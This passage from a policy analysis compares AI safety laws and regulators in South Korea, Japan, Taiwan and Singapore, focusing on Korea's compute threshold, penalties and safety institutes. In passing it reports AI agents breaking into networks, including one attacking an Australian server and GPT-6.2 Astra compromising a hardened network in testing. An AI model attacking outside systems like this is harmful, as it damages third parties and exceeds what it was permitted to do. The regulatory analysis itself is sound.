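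Finally, the developer is usually abroad. DeepSeek's concessions in Korea show that a foreign company will change its conduct to avoid losing a market, and Korea's penalties on worldwide revenue add to the pressure. That pressure is much weaker on a developer that earns nothing in the country, and when anyone can download the model. It doesn't help when an AI system can harm people who don't use it, as in Australia, where the agent could attack the server whether or not anyone there was an OpenAI customer. Any national regulator would have this problem, including one with a safety law.

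### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also called the AI framework act, has the most extensive provisions on powerful models of any Asian safety law outside China and Vietnam. The Act and its enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026. The regulator is the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the AI industry. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out the Act's duties, which can all apply to the same company at once.

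| Kind of AI | What the company must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI; label the output | Fine of up to 30 million won for giving no notice; corrective order for missing labels |
| High-impact AI, such as recruitment and loan screening | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, keep records for five years | Corrective order |
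| Large-scale AI | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; set up a risk management system; send the results to the minister | Corrective order |

Article 32's duty on large-scale AI comes closest to the concern behind the British test. It applies only if the developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) to train the system, the system uses the most advanced technology, and it is likely to have widespread and serious effects on people's fundamental rights. A draft ministry notice added detail on incident management and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations*.

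The law covers foreign companies whose systems affect users in Korea. Those without an office there must appoint a representative if they had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits the safety results for large-scale AI. DeepSeek, with about 50,000 daily Korean users in early 2025, would have been far below the user threshold.

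The penalties under the AI Framework Act are very low. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $22,000: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying a corrective order. Breaching the safety duty in Article 32 is not one of them, so a developer could be fined for it only after disobeying a ministry order to comply. For a company with 1 trillion won in revenue, the highest surcharge under the privacy act is 100 billion won, more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Framework Act.

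For now the ministry is not collecting even these fines. It promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". However, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. Companies therefore have to comply, but ordinary enforcement cannot begin before 22 January 2027.

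### Who counts as providing AI

The act's coverage is also uncertain. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed to the word "provide", ZDNet Korea reported. A bank that builds its own AI system to screen loan applications provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer under the act and need not tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not endorse this reading and said the government should rule it out.

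The privacy act may work better here, because its right over fully automated decisions applies regardless of who built the system. But that right probably doesn't apply if an employee makes the final decision, and under the AI law it is hard to determine how much the AI's score influenced the result.

The same argument about "providing" could matter much more for advanced models. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research might argue that it provides nothing, even though an agent running on that model can attack outside systems.

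Jeong Jun-hwa, of the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the act does not properly divide responsibility between developers and operators or help victims get compensation. Jeong wanted records that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, and a clear division between actions that need prior approval and those the agent may take alone. Kim Byoung-pil had asked the PIPC for much the same in its guide on agents, so two public bodies may answer the same questions in separate documents.

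Amendments to the act have so far dealt with other things. One set, due to take effect in July 2026, covers public-sector purchasing of AI and people with poor access to it, according to Shin & Kim. In October the ministry gained a legal basis for pooling training data built with government money, Newspim reported.

### Most Claude models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that cast doubt on the Korean threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article on how to measure progress. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes the company as adding that many "used considerably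 less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. These models would therefore fall below the Korean threshold, even though it counts total operations.

A developer of some of the world's most capable systems can therefore release most of its models in Korea without being subject to the duty on large-scale AI. A commenter on the forum post guessed that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold, so the Korean rule could still apply to them.

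The great advantage of a computing threshold is that a company knows before training whether it will cross it. A ministry without testers can also write it into a decree as a single number. Before the act took effect, the American think tank ITIF objected in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the threshold is a blunt measure and that the state should look at how systems perform. Anthropic's figures strengthen that objection. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires, a fixed threshold will miss more dangerous models each year.

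Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company treated a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, and said that relying on the old threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

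Labs usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. Unless the ministry investigates, it has to rely on each company to report whether it exceeded the threshold.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs set themselves common limits based partly on it. Kaplan welcomed the idea but named three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Neither measure would have shown the British institute that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, which the institute learned through testing.

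Korea could lower its threshold fairly easily because it is set in the decree, which the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly. A lower threshold would bring more developers' risk assessments to the ministry, but the ministry would need staff able to judge them.

### Japan, Taiwan and the countries still drafting

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, mostly sets out how the government will organise its work on AI. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. The act contains no penalties and does not let the government order a company to change or withdraw a system.

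Administrative guidance is thus harder to enforce under Japan's AI law than under its privacy law. When the PPC warned OpenAI in 2023, it could in theory have followed with a recommendation and an order. An official who gives advice under the AI Promotion Act can only repeat it or ask another regulator with a suitable law to step in. The act's defenders can argue that it covers every kind of AI risk, including those unrelated to personal data, and that companies selling to Japanese customers will rarely want a public dispute with the prime minister's office. That reluctance may be enough for a chatbot that gives false or offensive answers, but it is much less reassuring for a model that can break into networks, where a single refusal to follow advice could lead to serious harm.

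Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since early 2026, is also a framework law with no penalties of its own. It names the National Science and Technology Council as the lead authority, sets out principles such as safety and transparency, and directs the digital ministry to develop a risk classification that other ministries can use for their own industries. The privacy authority is to help those ministries build data protection into AI from the design stage. Any binding safety rule will have to come from a ministry acting under another law, so the strength of these rules will vary by industry.

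| Place | AI statute | Lead body | Power to compel an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | AI Strategic Headquarters | None; guidance and advice |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, 2026 | National Science and Technology Council | None in the act itself |
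| Thailand | Draft; new version in July 2026 | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Depends on the final text |
| Malaysia | Bill in preparation at the start of 2026 | Digital ministry | Depends on the final text |
| Singapore | No general AI law | IMDA | None for safety in general; voluntary tests |

In 2025, Thailand's drafters proposed letting each industry's regulator decide which uses of AI are high-risk or forbidden. Malaysia's National AI Office has separate working groups on subjects including safety, security and regulation, according to Aw in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In both countries, a privacy authority will probably have usable powers over AI companies before any safety regulator does.

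Singapore has chosen not to pass a general AI law. Lee Wan Sie, who leads AI governance and safety at the IMDA, told a privacy conference in July 2025 that regulation would always be "playing catch-up" with the technology, and that Singapore would focus on helping companies use AI responsibly. In *FPF at PDP Week 2025*, Ang and Akash describe the tools Singapore offers instead, including Project Moonshot, which tests language models and tries to provoke bad answers. This reasoning is fair for ordinary business software, but tests also go out of date quickly, and companies can ignore a voluntary test even when it is current.

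### What the safety institutes test

AI safety institutes are public research bodies that evaluate AI systems and develop ways to test them. Japan set one up in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government technology body. The institute has published guides on evaluating AI systems and on red-teaming. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, and Article 12 of the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis. Singapore's is based at a university research centre. India announced one in January 2025 that distributes research on subjects such as deepfake detection and bias reduction among universities and other partners.

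Their joint tests have examined how models behave in the region's languages. Aw describes an exercise by Singapore and Japan that covered ten languages besides English, including Japanese, Korean and Malay. It looked at harms such as violent crime, privacy breaches and jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Such tests are useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may accept it in another language. A later exercise by the international network of institutes examined risks from agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

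Singapore's assurance pilot, which matched testing firms with companies in 2025, tested finished applications, Aw reported. It did not test foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build their products. A bank's customer service bot could pass such a test even if its underlying model could write attack software.

None of these institutes can make a developer hand over a model, fix it or keep it off the market. In Korea, the ministry holds the legal powers and the institute supplies expertise. The institute publishes its guides as reference works, and its translated guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any institution's official position.

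The British institute is a research organisation and also has no power to impose penalties. It could test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off because OpenAI cooperated, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to act on the result. The advice that followed went to organisations that might be attacked.

### Powers in one place, testers in another

South Korea's privacy commission can investigate a company that leaks customer data, issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to 10% of the company's revenue, but it has no authority over the company's AI model capable of hacking. Researchers at ETRI may be able to measure the model's abilities, but they cannot penalize anyone. Japan and Singapore also divide these roles between privacy authorities and safety institutes, although Japan's PPC has weaker penalties and Singapore's two bodies work closely with the same agency.

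Korea's science ministry is a partial exception. It has a safety duty to enforce and an institute it can ask for help. But its fines are too small to matter, its threshold does not cover the right models, and it has so far shown no willingness to use its powers. Unlike the PIPC, it also has to promote the industry it regulates.

The division arose partly because legislatures give strong powers to bodies with settled rules, and there is no agreement yet on what level of hacking ability is safe. Researchers also learn more from companies that do not fear them. These are sensible reasons, but they are less persuasive now that a model can break into a well-defended network.

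### Widening the privacy authority's remit

One option is to let privacy authorities handle safety as well. Vietnam's legislature has partly done this by putting rules on harmful AI into its privacy law, and the PIPC wants the power to issue emergency orders, though only to protect personal data. The main argument for this approach is speed, because these authorities already have lawyers, inspection procedures and large penalties. Those in Korea, Japan and Hong Kong are also independent of the ministries that promote AI.

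The case against giving privacy authorities a safety remit is that the work needs different people. Korea's commission takes about a year to decide an average case with the staff it has, and adding hacking and weapons to its work would probably slow its privacy cases without making it competent in the new field. It would also have to decide how far it may restrict model outputs. Companies would find a single body with power over data, speech and capabilities hard to predict. A narrower change looks more useful, which is to require privacy authorities to pass on any evidence of dangerous capabilities they find during investigations.

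### Giving the institutes powers, or creating a new regulator

ITIF and McCandlish both argue, in different ways, that rules should depend on what a model can do. If they are right, someone has to find out what models can do, which is a good argument for giving safety institutes a right to test the strongest models before release. The main objection is that labs may cooperate less. A lab that now lends an institute a model without safeguards and answers its engineers' questions may supply only what the law requires once the institute can punish it. University centres and research institutes are also badly suited to issuing orders, because they have no procedure for hearing a company's side or handling appeals.

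Testing and enforcement can be separate. The institute could run the test while a ministry or commission required the company to take part and acted on the result. Fear of sanctions would still affect how open companies are, but the researchers would not impose them.

In November 2026, Australia's government announced a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, a power the Asian institutes lack. The plan followed a breach that no existing Australian law dealt with properly, and it would give the public one office to hold responsible. But a new regulator takes years to set up and would compete with the institutes and the labs for the few people who know how to test advanced models. Small countries might not find enough of them.

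On 6 November 2026, South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy adopted a framework under which ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, reports that members of the current National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The council worried that the bills would contradict one another. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, the council made an exception for defence and security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover and which will get a separate law.

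Jeong would go even more slowly, and told the November seminar that the government should assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before making it. This is good advice for a labelling requirement, since a bad rule costs money and waiting does little harm. It is harder to follow for hacking, because the best British result went from a small, weak network to a hardened one in about eight months.

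### Formal cooperation

The simplest proposal is to leave each body's powers unchanged and require the bodies to work together. The British institute built its harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its testers had help from people who defend real networks. Singapore already has much of this arrangement because its privacy commission is part of the IMDA. In Korea, the privacy commission could ask the safety institute to check whether a company's filters work, and the ministry could show the commission the risk assessments it receives. Such exchanges need a legal basis because the files contain trade secrets and sometimes personal data, and because officials who are allowed to share them often won't unless the law requires it.

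Jeong made a related suggestion to handle compensation by linking the AI law to existing rules on damages and to insurance. This would also help with some harms that neither regulator covers, such as an agent's mistaken purchase.

Working together does not give these bodies a power that none of them has. If Singapore's safety institute found that a model could break into well-defended networks, the privacy commission could not order the developer to fix it. In Japan, the headquarters could advise the developer, and the PPC could check how it handled personal data.

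Cooperation could achieve more in Korea, because the ministry can already issue a binding order. The government could bring more models under Article 32 by lowering the threshold in the decree. Compulsory testing of a model's abilities, and fines of more than $22,000 for companies that refuse, would probably require amending the act, the route the council prefers. The amendments would work much better if the ministry also started enforcing the duty when the grace period ends.
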